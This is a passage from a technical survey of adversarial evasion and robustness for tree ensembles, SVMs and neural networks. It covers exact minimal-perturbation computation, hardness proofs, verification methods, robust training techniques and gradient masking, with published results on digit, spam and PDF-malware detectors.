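Chen and colleagues report exact average distances for gradient-boosted trees under L-infinity, with features scaled from 0 to 1. The average was 0.057, or about 15 of 255 grey levels, for a model that tells handwritten 2s from 6s. It was 0.011, less than three grey levels, for all ten digits, and only 0.00076 for a web-spam detector. Kantchelian and colleagues also found tree ensembles the easiest to evade of the models they compared on digits. Boxes can lie farther from the data, however. For trees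 trained for robustness on the 2s and 6s, Chen and colleagues found an average distance of 0.313.

### Three stumps under four norms

A stump is a tree with a single test. Suppose that three stumps on three separate features vote on a file, each with +1 for malicious and −1 for legitimate. All three vote malicious, and each threshold is 0.05 away from the file's value. Flipping one vote lowers the score from 3 to 1, and flipping two lowers it to −1, so the attacker has to move two features by 0.05 each. The table compares this with other votes whose thresholds are just as close:

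| Detector | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stump | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Three stumps, separate features | 2 | 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.05 |
| 101 stumps, separate features | 51 | 2.55 | 0.357 | 0.05 |
| 101 stumps, same feature and threshold | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding stumps that vote on separate features means a sparse attack must change many more features, but it gives no protection under L-infinity, because the attacker can cross every threshold with the same size of perturbation it takes to cross one. If all the stumps test the same feature at the same threshold, adding more does not help under any norm.

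### Why the worst case is hard

If the stumps have equal votes and equal distances, the attacker can flip any majority of them. In general, both votes and distances vary. Suppose that a file scores 9 and that the attacker can flip three stumps. Flipping the first lowers the score by 6 and requires moving the file an L1 distance of 4. Flipping either of the other two lowers the score by 5 and requires a distance of 3.5. The first flip gives the largest drop per unit of distance, but the shortest evasion leaves it out. Flipping the other two lowers the score by 10 over a total distance of 7, while any pair that includes the first requires 7.5.

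This is the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. It is NP-complete, meaning a proposed solution is easy to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Wang and colleagues showed how to turn any knapsack problem into a stump ensemble with one stump for each item. The item's value becomes the drop in score, and its weight determines the distance to the threshold. Evading stump ensembles under L1 or L2 is therefore also NP-complete.

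The other two norms avoid this difficulty. Under L0, the attacker only needs to compute the largest possible drop from each feature and change the features with the largest drops. Under L-infinity, each feature has its own limit, so the attacker can pick the best value for each one separately and add up the results. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute the exact worst case for boosted stumps.

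For ensembles of deeper trees, the problem is hard under every norm. Kantchelian and colleagues proved this from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "v₁ or not v₂ or v₃", and the task is to find values of true and false for the variables that satisfy every clause. The proof translates a formula with m clauses into m trees. (The signs are again reversed here.)

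1. Each variable becomes a feature, with x_i > 0.5 standing for true.
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. Exactly one path corresponds to a false clause. For the clause above, it is the path with x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ > 0.5 and x₃ ≤ 0.5.
3. The leaf at the end of that path scores +m, and all other leaves score −1.

If an input satisfies every clause, the total is −m. If it violates at least one, the total is at least m − (m − 1) = 1. An input with a negative total therefore exists if and only if the formula has a solution, so a fast method for evading every tree ensemble would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

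The proof concerns whether any legitimate input exists. Real attackers usually know some legitimate files, so they already have the answer. However, the knapsack argument also applies when an evasion is known to exist, for example because flipping all the stumps works, and the hard part is finding one that changes the input only a little. Both results are about the worst case, so they don't show how hard trained ensembles are to evade in practice.

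| Model | L0 | L1 and L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | fast | fast | fast |
| Ensemble of stumps | fast | NP-complete | fast |
| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues compute exact minimal perturbations by translating the problem into a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints, and some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can often rule out large groups of solutions without trying each one.

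For the example tree, the program describes the altered file x′ with two kinds of variables. Predicate variables record the outcome of each test: p = 1 if x′₁ < 2, q = 1 if x′₁ < 1, and r = 1 if x′₂ < 1, and each is 0 otherwise. The leaf variables A, B, C and D equal 1 for the leaf that the file reaches and 0 for the rest. The constraints are:

- q ≤ p, because a value below 1 is also below 2;
- A + B + C + D = 1, because the file reaches exactly one leaf;
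- A + B = p = 1 − (C + D), which links the first test to its two branches;
- A ≤ q ≤ 1 − B and C ≤ r ≤ 1 − D, which do the same for the two later tests;
- 2A − B + C − 2D < 0, because the altered file has to score below zero.

The objective measures the distance from the original file at (0, 3). Each predicate variable shows on which side of a threshold the new value lies, and the cheapest value on that side is either the original one or the nearest edge. The number of changed features (L0) is

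1 − q + r,

and the squared L2 distance is

4 − 3p − q + 4r.

Leaving x₁ below 1 gives p = q = 1 and an objective value of zero, but then A = 1 and the file still scores 2. With p = 1 and q = r = 0, the constraints force B = 1. The score is then −1 and both objectives equal 1, which matches the result of the search through the leaves.

For an ensemble, the program has a set of leaf variables for each tree, and the last constraint sums the scores of all the trees. Trees that use the same threshold share its predicate variable, and constraints like q ≤ p connect different thresholds on the same feature. Without these links, the solver could place x₁ below 1 in one tree and above 2 in another. Under L-infinity, the program minimises one additional variable, which must be at least as large as the change to each feature.

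The program can also include constraints that real inputs must satisfy. For example, if exactly one of K binary features can be 1, then exactly K − 1 of the predicates "x_i < 0.5" must be true. If keyword counts can only increase, every predicate that is false for the original file must stay false.

### Changing one feature at a time

The program's size grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble, but solving it can take very long. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore give a fast approximate attack for L0, which repeatedly changes the single feature that lowers the score most until the score falls below zero.

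Trying every possible change separately would be slow, because each trial requires a new pass through all the trees. Symbolic prediction instead walks through each tree once, tracking what would have to change for the file to reach each node. It abandons a branch once reaching it requires changes to two features. From (0, 3) in the example tree, it records that any x₁ from 1 up to 2 lowers the score by 3 and that any x₁ of 2 or more lowers it by 4. It drops leaf C, which requires changes to both features. The algorithm then combines the records from all the trees to find the feature and interval with the largest total drop. The time for one step grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

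In the example, the attack moves x₁ to 2 instead of 1 because leaf D has the lower score. Both moves change one feature, so their L0 distance is the same, but moving to 2 doubles the distance under the other norms. The greedy attack can also get stuck. Suppose a tree scores −1 if x₁ and x₂ are both at least 1, and +1 otherwise. From (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the score at +1, but raising both to 1 lowers it to −1.

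### Exact and approximate verification

Verifying an input means proving that no change within a given budget alters its label. An exact verifier can determine whether any input is safe, given enough time. An approximate verifier may fail to certify a safe input but never certifies an unsafe one, so the largest budget it certifies is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation.

Chen and colleagues turned verification under L-infinity into a graph problem. Every leaf within the attacker's reach becomes a node, and an edge connects two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a common region, whereas three circles can overlap in pairs without sharing one. The attacker can therefore reach a set of leaves, one from each tree, if and only if every two of them are connected by an edge.

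Listing all such sets can take exponential time, so the approximate version divides the trees into small groups. It finds the lowest total that each group can reach and adds these totals as if the groups were independent. Suppose one tree scores −1 if x₁ < 0 and +2 otherwise, and another scores −1 if x₁ ≥ 1 and +2 otherwise. From x₁ = 0.5 with a budget of 1, an attacker can push either tree to −1. If each tree is its own group, the minima add up to −2, which does not rule out an evasion. But x₁ cannot be both below 0 and at least 1, so the two trees cannot both score −1. Treating them as one group gives the true minimum, −1 + 2 = 1, which certifies the input.

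On ordinary boosted trees for nine tasks, the resulting lower limits averaged between 66% and 100% of the exact distance. For HIGGS, a dataset of particle collisions, the mixed-integer solver took 68 minutes per input and the approximate method took 1.3 seconds. Allowing the integer variables to take fractional values worked much worse. For the 2s and 6s, it gave a lower limit of 0.016, compared with an exact distance of 0.057, and took half as long as the full program. An attack that saw only the model's labels overestimated the distance, averaging 0.152. For web spam, its average was about 35 times the exact distance.

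Later work has sped up verification, but the problem remains hard. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) introduced Veritas, which narrows the gap between an upper and a lower bound when it cannot solve a problem exactly. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) used the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues on random forests for ten datasets, and six of the runs hit a six-hour limit. Searching only the most relevant features shortened one of the other runs from 5.6 hours to 13 minutes but missed about 11% of the evasions.

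Gerlach and colleagues solved the same program with open-source software and found that the solving time rose steeply with the number and depth of the trees. Boosted trees took roughly a tenth as long to verify as random forests. The tuned models also differed in size, so the type of ensemble may not explain the whole difference.

Another approach is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than twice the attack budget apart. With a budget of 0.1, a feature at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6, and thresholds more than 0.2 apart cannot both lie in that range. The attacker can therefore use each feature against at most one tree. Under L-infinity, the exact worst case is the sum of each tree's lowest reachable leaf score. Under the other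 norms, the attacker still has to divide one budget among the trees, so verification is still a knapsack problem and remains NP-hard, but an algorithm similar to the usual one for knapsack problems works well in practice. Calzavara and colleagues found verification up to a hundred times faster than with existing tools and judged the restricted ensembles accurate enough for practical use.

All these methods start from a given input. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, instead study whether changing chosen features can alter the label anywhere in the input space. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that this problem is NP-hard even for stumps and a single chosen feature. The solver has to find values for the other features that bring the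 score close enough to zero for the chosen feature to change its sign. With improvements to the mixed-integer program, their tool handled ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8. They also steer the search towards realistic inputs, because an unrestricted search on MNIST can return pairs of meaningless blobs.

Naik and colleagues count the sensitive cells, those from which a change to the chosen features can shift the score by more than a set amount. Their approximate counter solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within half an hour each. It solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. On one dataset of census records, stronger regularisation reduced the number of sensitive cells while hardly affecting accuracy.

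The same geometry is useful outside security. *CERBO* (2026) intersects boxes across trees to certify recourse, the changes a person can make to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Recourse is mathematically close to evasion, but the person is meant to be able to change the decision.

### Glitches

Thresholds that lie close together can also produce a narrow strip in which the label differs from the labels on both sides. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, give the example of an admissions model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. They define a glitch by three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ in only one feature, with x in the middle. The score at x has to be lower than at both outer points or higher than at both. The magnitude of the glitch is

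min(|g(x) − g(x⁻)|, |g(x) − g(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|,

the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points.

The example tree has a glitch at x₂ = 0. As x₁ increases, the score is 2 up to the threshold at 1, then −1 up to the threshold at 2, and 1 from there on. The smaller jump is 2 and the outer points can be barely more than 1 apart, so the magnitude is just under 2. If the second threshold were at 1.01, the magnitude would be almost 200. (Chandra and colleagues state that the two thresholds must belong to different trees, but this single tree is a counterexample.)

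A linear classifier has no glitches, because its score always moves in the same direction as a feature increases. Chandra and colleagues prove that a glitch's magnitude is at most L/2 when the score's steepest slope is L, which limits glitches in RBF-kernel SVMs. Tree scores jump, so this limit does not apply to them. Finding glitches in tree ensembles is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4. Chandra and colleagues searched for them using three linked copies of Kantchelian and colleagues' variables, one for each point in a glitch, and found glitches in almost every published model they examined.

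In one model that predicts whether a breast mass is malignant, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as the number of concave points in the cell outlines increased slightly, with all other features fixed. More concave points usually indicate a higher risk, and three oncologists independently confirmed that the drop was an anomaly.

Chandra and colleagues propose glitches as a more selective warning sign than a nearby boundary, since a nearby boundary may be correctly placed. A standard verifier searched near 2,200 test inputs for a classifier trained on the public ijcnn1 dataset and found 258 inputs whose label a small change could alter. For 35 of these, nearby training examples had different labels, so a boundary was expected there. For 137, the nearby training examples all had the same label, and for the other 86 there were too few to tell. A separate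 search near sampled test inputs found 34 glitches.

An attacker can easily reach a legitimate strip between two malicious regions from either side. But an ensemble without glitches can still be easy to evade. The three stumps have no glitches, since each feature has only one threshold, but changes of 0.05 to two features are enough to evade them. In the same local tests, one model had 2,352 nearby label changes and no glitches. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but have not tested this.

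## Changing the shape of tree boundaries in training

Ordinary training puts thresholds wherever they best separate the classes, even if that is right next to the data. If this is the main reason tree ensembles are easy to evade, choosing thresholds by a different rule should make them much more robust. If the main reason is instead the box shape of the trees' decision regions, a new rule should make little difference.

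### Scoring a split under attack

The Gini impurity is a common measure of purity. For the files on one side of a threshold, it equals 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of legitimate and malicious files. It is 0 if all the files belong to one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. Ordinary training averages it over both sides, weighted by the number of files on each, and picks the threshold with the lowest average.

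Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed robust splitting in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. This method gives each threshold the worst score an attacker could cause by moving each file up to ε along the tested feature, which can push nearby files across the threshold.

Suppose that five legitimate files contain 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 scripts and five malicious files contain 10, 13, 14, 15 and 16. Each file can gain or lose up to two scripts. Three of the possible thresholds compare as follows:

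| Threshold | Impurity without attack | Worst impurity under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 9.5 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 11.5 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Ordinary training picks a threshold of 9.5, which separates the classes perfectly. But the files with 9 and 10 scripts can then both cross it, which leaves each side with four files of one class and one of the other. A threshold of 6.5 misclassifies the file with 9 scripts from the start, but no file can cross it. Robust splitting therefore picks 6.5, which causes one certain error but avoids two possible ones.

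The choice of threshold depends on which files can move and in which direction. If only malicious files can move, thresholds 6.5 and 9.5 tie at 0.17. If malicious files can only gain scripts, 9.5 still separates the classes perfectly under attack, because extra scripts take those files further from the threshold.

With k files in reach of a threshold, the attacker has 2ᵏ ways to distribute them, and training has to repeat the calculation for every candidate threshold. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four cases: no file moves, all files in reach go left, all go right, or all switch sides. Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, found a direct formula for the Gini impurity. It rests on the fact that a split is least informative when both sides have the same mix of classes. Let L₀ and R₀ be the numbers of legitimate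 files on the left and right, L₁ and R₁ the malicious files that cannot cross, and I the malicious files that can. If only malicious files move, the attacker should place

x = (L₀(R₁ + I) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

of those I files on the left, or as close to that number as possible. At the threshold of 9.5, x is 5 × (4 + 1)/5 = 5. Only one malicious file is in reach, so the attacker moves that one. The resulting algorithm, GROOT, also passes files down the tree as the attacker would have placed them, so later splits take the earlier attacks into account. It was about a hundred times faster than TREANT, an earlier method that runs a numerical solver for every split.

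### Effect on accuracy and distance

Vos and Verwer trained single trees of depth 4 on 14 datasets and attacked them with L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1. Average robust accuracy was 56% for ordinary trees and 77% for trees trained with GROOT. GROOT raised robust accuracy from 34% to 87% on a spam dataset but did not change it on two others.

For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues computed exact minimal perturbations with the solver method of Kantchelian and colleagues. Each cell gives the value for ordinary training first and for robust splitting second:

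| Task | Accuracy | Mean L1 distance | Mean L2 distance | Mean L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 99.8%, 99.7% | 0.72, 1.84 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.064, 0.315 |
| Diabetes | 77.3%, 78.6% | 0.081, 0.150 | 0.059, 0.135 | 0.047, 0.114 |
| Non-coding RNA | 96.5%, 88.0% | 0.059, 0.065 | 0.047, 0.062 | 0.034, 0.054 |

Training assumed an L-infinity attacker, but the L1 and L2 distances also grew, partly because a perturbation's L-infinity norm is never greater than its L2 norm, which is never greater than its L1 norm. If no evasion exists within an L-infinity budget of ε, none exists within an L1 or L2 budget of ε either. This does not hold for L0, because an attacker who can change one feature by any amount can cross a threshold at any distance.

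Robust splitting barely reduced accuracy on the digits, but it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on the RNA data, where it also increased the distance much less. Growing shallower trees was no substitute for robust splitting, because on all ten digits ordinary boosted trees remained far less robust at every depth that Chen and colleagues tried.

### Boosting with a guaranteed bound

Robust splitting evaluates each split separately, so a good score for each split does not guarantee that the whole ensemble withstands an attack. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein include the rest of the ensemble in the calculation. They use the exponential loss, exp(−y g(x)), which shrinks as the score moves further to the correct side. Before adding a stump, they compute how far an attacker could already push each training point's score in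 the wrong direction. They then choose the new threshold and its two leaf values to minimise the total worst-case loss. For a given threshold, this problem is convex, so a search over the leaf values cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

For deeper trees, the exact worst case is too hard to compute at every training step. Andriushchenko and Hein instead treat the trees as independent, as approximate verification does, and add up the values of the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree. The loss computed from this sum is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so lowering it during training yields a valid guarantee. They prune each new tree to ensure that it reduces this bound.

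They compared boosted trees of depth 4 under L-infinity attacks. Each cell gives the test error and then the robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy:

| Task | Budget | Ordinary training | Robust splitting | Guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 0.4%, 89.6% | 0.5%, 6.9% | 0.7%, 3.8% |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7%, 81.0% | 0.7%, 13.1% | 0.7%, 6.6% |
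| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7%, 99.8% | 3.1%, 13.2% | 3.6%, 8.0% |
| Non-coding RNA | 0.025 | 3.4%, 37.6% | 10.2%, 24.2% | 6.9%, 21.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7%, 55.2% | 22.1%, 40.3% | 27.3%, 35.7% |
| Two road signs | 8/255 | 0.9%, 6.0% | 1.5%, 9.7% | 2.6%, 4.7% |

Training on the bound gave the lowest robust error on every task. The bound was also tight. For the 2s and 6s, it was 4.1%, against an exact robust error of 3.8%. On the same digits, this kind of training also cut the robust error of boosted stumps from 99.9% to 9.2%, while their ordinary error rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

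The choice of thresholds explains much of the gain on digits. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are fully black or white (0 or 1). Any threshold in between separates the two values equally well, but ordinary training often chose one very close to 0 or 1, which a tiny change to the pixel can cross. Training with the guaranteed bound put almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. Data without such wide gaps leave less room for improvement, which may be why the RNA results are weaker.

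### The model or the splits

These comparisons keep the type of model and change only the training, so much of the weakness can be attributed to the choice of splits. To measure the rest, we need to know how well any classifier could do. Vos and Verwer (2021) derived this upper limit in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. If an attacker can turn two files of different classes into the same input, no classifier can be robust on both. Every classifier therefore makes at least as many errors under attack as the largest number of such pairs that share no file.

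In the example with ten files, every conflicting pair includes the legitimate file with 9 scripts, so any classifier must make at least one error and the ceiling is 90%. The robust stump, with its threshold of 6.5, reaches this ceiling, so no SVM or neural network could do better on these files. A threshold of 9.5 achieves only 80%.

Vos and Verwer also trained trees that are provably the most robust of their depth. A solver chooses all the splits at once and counts a training file as an error if it can reach any leaf with the wrong label. GROOT, which chooses one split at a time, usually came within 5% of the robust accuracy of these optimal trees and at worst reached about 87% of it. In some cases, optimal trees with only one or two levels of splits achieved the highest robust accuracy possible for any classifier.

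Choosing one split at a time can still fail badly. Suppose a file is malicious if exactly one of two features is high. Neither feature is useful by itself, so a greedy method finds no good first split, although a tree with two levels separates the classes. For most datasets, the solver could prove optimality only up to depth 2, and all these comparisons use training data. On a dataset about blood donors, the ceiling shows that no model can beat always predicting the more common class at a budget of 0.1. This was one of the two datasets on which GROOT had brought no improvement, so its result there is not evidence against robust splitting.

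The type of model matters more for photographs than for digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees misclassified 58.5% of the images without an attack and 74.7% under attack at a budget of 8/255. The best certified neural network they cite misclassified 50.5% without an attack and at most 68.0% under attack. On all ten handwritten digits, their trees had an error of 2.7% and a guaranteed robust error of 12.5%, compared with 1.7% and 8.1% for the network. Thresholds on single pixels suit digits much better than photographs, and moving the thresholds in training cannot remove this difference.

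### The 2025 comparison

Gerlach and colleagues compared eight training methods on six datasets and tuned each for both ordinary and robust accuracy. The table gives ordinary accuracy and then robust accuracy for four of them:

| Dataset | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Boosting with robust splits | Boosting with guaranteed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 77%, 10% | 77%, 76% | 74%, 41% | 78%, 78% |
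| Malware prediction | 58%, 41% | 59%, 58% | 59%, 46% | 60%, 60% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92%, 83% | 94%, 92% | 91%, 80% | 92%, 90% |
| Wine | 97%, 86% | 97%, 86% | 95%, 87% | 94%, 83% |
| German credit | 73%, 70% | 70%, 69% | 73%, 70% | 73%, 72% |
| Adult (income) | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% | 85%, 85% |

On the fraud data, L-infinity perturbations of at most 0.00015 defeated the ordinary forest on most inputs, while the GROOT forest lost one point of accuracy. Both are random forests with the same accuracy when not under attack, so the difference comes from training. A small loss under attack should be interpreted with some caution, because a model that always gives the same answer also loses no accuracy. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some ordinary boosted models on this dataset moved toward giving constant answers.

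On the last three datasets, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness did about as well as the specialised methods. Boosting with robust splits improved little on ordinary boosting except on the fraud data, and Gerlach and colleagues could not explain why. Boosting with the guaranteed bound was among the most robust methods, but it took 47 minutes to train on the fraud data, compared with 2.5 seconds for GROOT. Gerlach and colleagues judged forests built with GROOT or with robust splits to be the most efficient to train.

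### Adversarial boosting and its side effect

Three years before robust splitting, Kantchelian and colleagues tried to harden boosted trees by training them on evasions. Their classifier told 2s from 6s and had 11,876 training images. In each boosting round, their fast greedy attack changed up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every image, too few to make a 2 look like a 6. They then fitted the next tree to the original images and the altered ones, which kept their correct labels. After 1,000 rounds, training had used more than 11 million altered images, though never more than 24,000 images in any one round.

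The hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for ordinary boosted trees. An attacker had to change more pixels to evade it than to evade the RBF-kernel SVM, previously the most robust model in the comparison. But when the changes were measured by L1, L2 or L-infinity distance, the hardened model was easier to evade than ordinary boosted trees.

The gain under L0 is less well established than the losses under the other three norms. The exact solver had not finished after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues report the best evasions it found in an hour. The true minimal perturbations may be smaller, which could only increase the losses but could reduce the gain. The search also started from evasions found by the same greedy attack that had produced the training images.

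Geometry explains how the two effects can go together. Under L0, only the number of thresholds that an attacker has to cross on separate features matters, and not how far away they are. Training on sparse attacks therefore rewards a model for spreading its decision over many pixels, even if each threshold lies close to the data. Stumps that vote on separate features show the difference:

| Detector | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
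|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stump, threshold 0.4 away | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Five stumps, thresholds 0.05 away | 3 | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.05 |
| Five stumps, thresholds 0.4 away | 3 | 1.2 | 0.69 | 0.4 |

Replacing the first detector with the second triples the number of features an attacker has to change but makes evasion easier under every other norm. The third detector resists both kinds of attack, so the conflict is avoidable. Resisting both requires enough features with wide gaps between the classes, and a training method that optimizes for both. By contrast, for a linear classifier with a fixed score and weight length, spreading the weights evenly always shortens the L-infinity distance.

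Chen and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that each round of adversarial boosting corrects only later trees and leaves the first, fragile ones in the ensemble. This may explain why robustness did not improve under the other norms, but not why it improved under L0. Deeper trees cannot be the whole explanation either. Kantchelian and colleagues had raised the depth from 4 to 6, but Chen and colleagues increased all three distances with the same depth and number of trees.

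### Monotone trees

Another option restricts the direction of the boundary instead of its distance. Trees, like linear detectors, can be monotone, so that adding content never lowers the malicious score. The malicious region then has no upper edge, so if it contains a file with three scripts and one comment, it also contains every file with at least three scripts and at least one comment.

A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so constraining each tree is enough. One way is to reject any split that would give the side with higher feature values a lower score than the other side. After an accepted split, the midpoint between the two scores becomes the maximum score for all later leaves on the lower-value side and the minimum for those on the higher-value side. This rule would reject the split in the second tree of the toy ensemble introduced at the start, because that tree lowers the score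 once a file has three comments.

The restriction lowers accuracy because the classifier can no longer treat content typical of legitimate files as evidence that a file is legitimate. In the example with ten files, malicious files have more scripts, so the tree can still use the threshold of 9.5 and loses no accuracy. If the class labels were reversed, a monotone tree could not use the feature at all. Incer and colleagues (2018) found that a monotone classifier detected about 13% less Windows malware than an unrestricted one.

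GROOT can apply a similar restriction to selected features. Vos and Verwer let the user specify whether attackers can raise each feature, lower it or both, and by how much. The user can also specify whether attackers change only malicious files. Suppose attackers can raise a feature of malicious files without limit. If the labels in the example were reversed, all five malicious files could cross any threshold that separates them from the legitimate ones. The worst-case impurity would then be 0.5, the same as without a split, so training would gain nothing from splitting on that feature.

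### Enclosing the legitimate files

Monotone trees make the malicious region unbounded in the directions the attacker can move. Russu instead tries to bound the legitimate region, which ordinary trees often leave unbounded, by combining a random forest with one-class SVMs. A one-class SVM trains on a single class and draws a boundary around most of the training points. With an RBF kernel, it classifies points far from them as anomalous.

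In Russu's detector, a random forest trained on both classes scores each file, and a one-class SVM trained only on legitimate files measures how unusual the file is. A second one-class SVM takes these two outputs as its features and learns which combinations are normal for legitimate files. An attacker may add enough legitimate content to a malicious file to get a low score from the forest, but the combined detector can still catch the file if it is unlike real legitimate files.

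Russu tested this on 17,826 PDF files containing JavaScript and 6,776 Flash files. The features were counts of calls to the 100 built-in functions that best distinguished malware from legitimate files. The simulated attacker copied calls from legitimate files into malware and removed none. Both detectors operated at a false-alarm rate of 0.2% for PDFs and 1% for Flash. As the attacker added calls from more legitimate files, the forest's detection rate dropped considerably, especially for Flash, while the combined detector remained much more secure.

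Without an attack, the combined detector performed about as well as the better of two forests, one trained on all features and the other on the selected 100. Russu describes the loss in accuracy as misclassifying a small fraction of legitimate files, but gives no figure.

However, the simulated attack probably favoured the combined detector. Copying in calls from dozens of legitimate files can produce counts that no single legitimate file has, and a one-class SVM detects such unusual counts. An attacker who knew about the one-class SVM could add only as many calls as a typical legitimate file contains, or search for a change that gets past both parts of the detector. Russu leaves more sophisticated attacks to future work.

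## When an attack fails although the boundary is near

Russu's combined detector withstood an attack that ignored its one-class SVMs, so the result does not show how close the detector's boundary was to the malicious files. Many measurements of nonlinear classifiers have the same limitation. If an attack failed to find a nearby point across the boundary because the gradient was zero or pointed the wrong way, the failure is a case of gradient masking.

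### One attack on three surfaces

Gradient descent repeats the step

x ← x − t ∇g(x),

where t sets the length of the step, and stops when the score no longer falls. If a step exceeds the budget, the attacker moves the point back to the nearest allowed one.

On a plane, where the gradient is the same everywhere, descent cannot get stuck and finds the true worst case.

For an RBF-kernel SVM, the gradient is

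∇g(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ (xᵢ − x) exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Each support vector contributes in proportion to its kernel value, so distant ones have almost no influence on the direction of descent. In the one-feature detector with γ = 1, a malicious support vector at 0 and a legitimate one at 2, the slope at x = −0.5 is 0.77, so descent moves a malicious file left, away from the nearby malicious support vector. With b = −0.1, the file passes once it is below −1.52. With b = 0.1, the score levels off at 0.1 and the attack fails, although the file could evade detection at 1.07, on the other side of the peak in the score. Enclosing the legitimate class thus makes descent miss the only remaining evasion, so the measured gain in robustness can be larger than the real one.

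Inside a tree ensemble's box, the gradient is zero whether the nearest threshold is 0.05 away or 5. Descent cannot take a single step.

The same attack therefore gives the exact minimal perturbation for a linear classifier, an upper bound on it for an RBF-kernel SVM, and no information about trees. Ranking classifiers by their robustness to this attack favours those on which the attack works worst.

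### The 2013 experiment with PDF malware

Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem in 2013. They used 500 malicious PDF files from a public collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web, and averaged their results over five random splits into 500 training and 500 test files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, with each count capped at 100. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. The detection threshold allowed 0.5% false alarms.

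The attacker evaded the linear SVM almost every time with 5 to 10 keyword additions, regardless of the penalty for training errors. The attack added whichever keyword lowered the score most until that keyword's count reached its cap, then moved to the next one. The first keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing on the web. The RBF-kernel SVM took more additions to evade. Neural networks seemed much more robust than either SVM, but Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of the score, where the attack's descent stopped after a few steps or never started.

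They then added a term that pulls the altered file towards legitimate ones:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁/h).

The sum, which they call the mimicry component, runs over n legitimate files that the attacker knows and is large where such files are dense. The constant h sets how far its pull reaches, and λ sets how strong the pull is. They chose λ = 500 to match h = 10 and the 50 nearest legitimate files, because the slope of the term shrinks in proportion to 1/(nh).

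In the one-feature example with b = 0.1, suppose the attacker knows one legitimate file, at 2, and sets λ = 10 and h = 1. At x = −0.5 the pull to the right is 10 × exp(−2.5) = 0.82, which outweighs the slope of 0.77. Descent now crosses the hill and ends at 2, where the score is −0.88.

On the PDFs, the mimicry term made the attack on the linear SVM less successful, because the direct path was already the best one and any detour used up some of the allowed keyword additions. Against the RBF-kernel SVM with γ = 1, the term significantly raised the success rate of an attacker who knew the classifier, and it helped even more against neural networks. Part of the RBF-kernel SVM's apparent advantage therefore came from the search failing to find evasions that existed. The experiment cannot show how much of the advantage was real, because the improved attack can also miss evasions. It can only add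 keywords, so it cannot imitate legitimate files that contain fewer of them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) adds that the term can steer the attacker away from evasions that lie far from all data. Such evasions exist when the boundary encloses the malicious class, so an attacker who does not know which class it encloses should try the attack both with and without the term.

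### Narrow kernels and hidden gradients

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, measured how the success of descent depends on the kernel's width. They trained RBF-kernel SVMs on pairs of digits from MNIST and from USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, and on spam. An attack counted as successful if the label changed within 30 steps, because more steps would have made the changes obvious. For the MNIST digits 3 and 4, the results were:

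| γ | Accuracy | 3s that evaded | 3s: close support vectors | 4s that evaded | 4s: close support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
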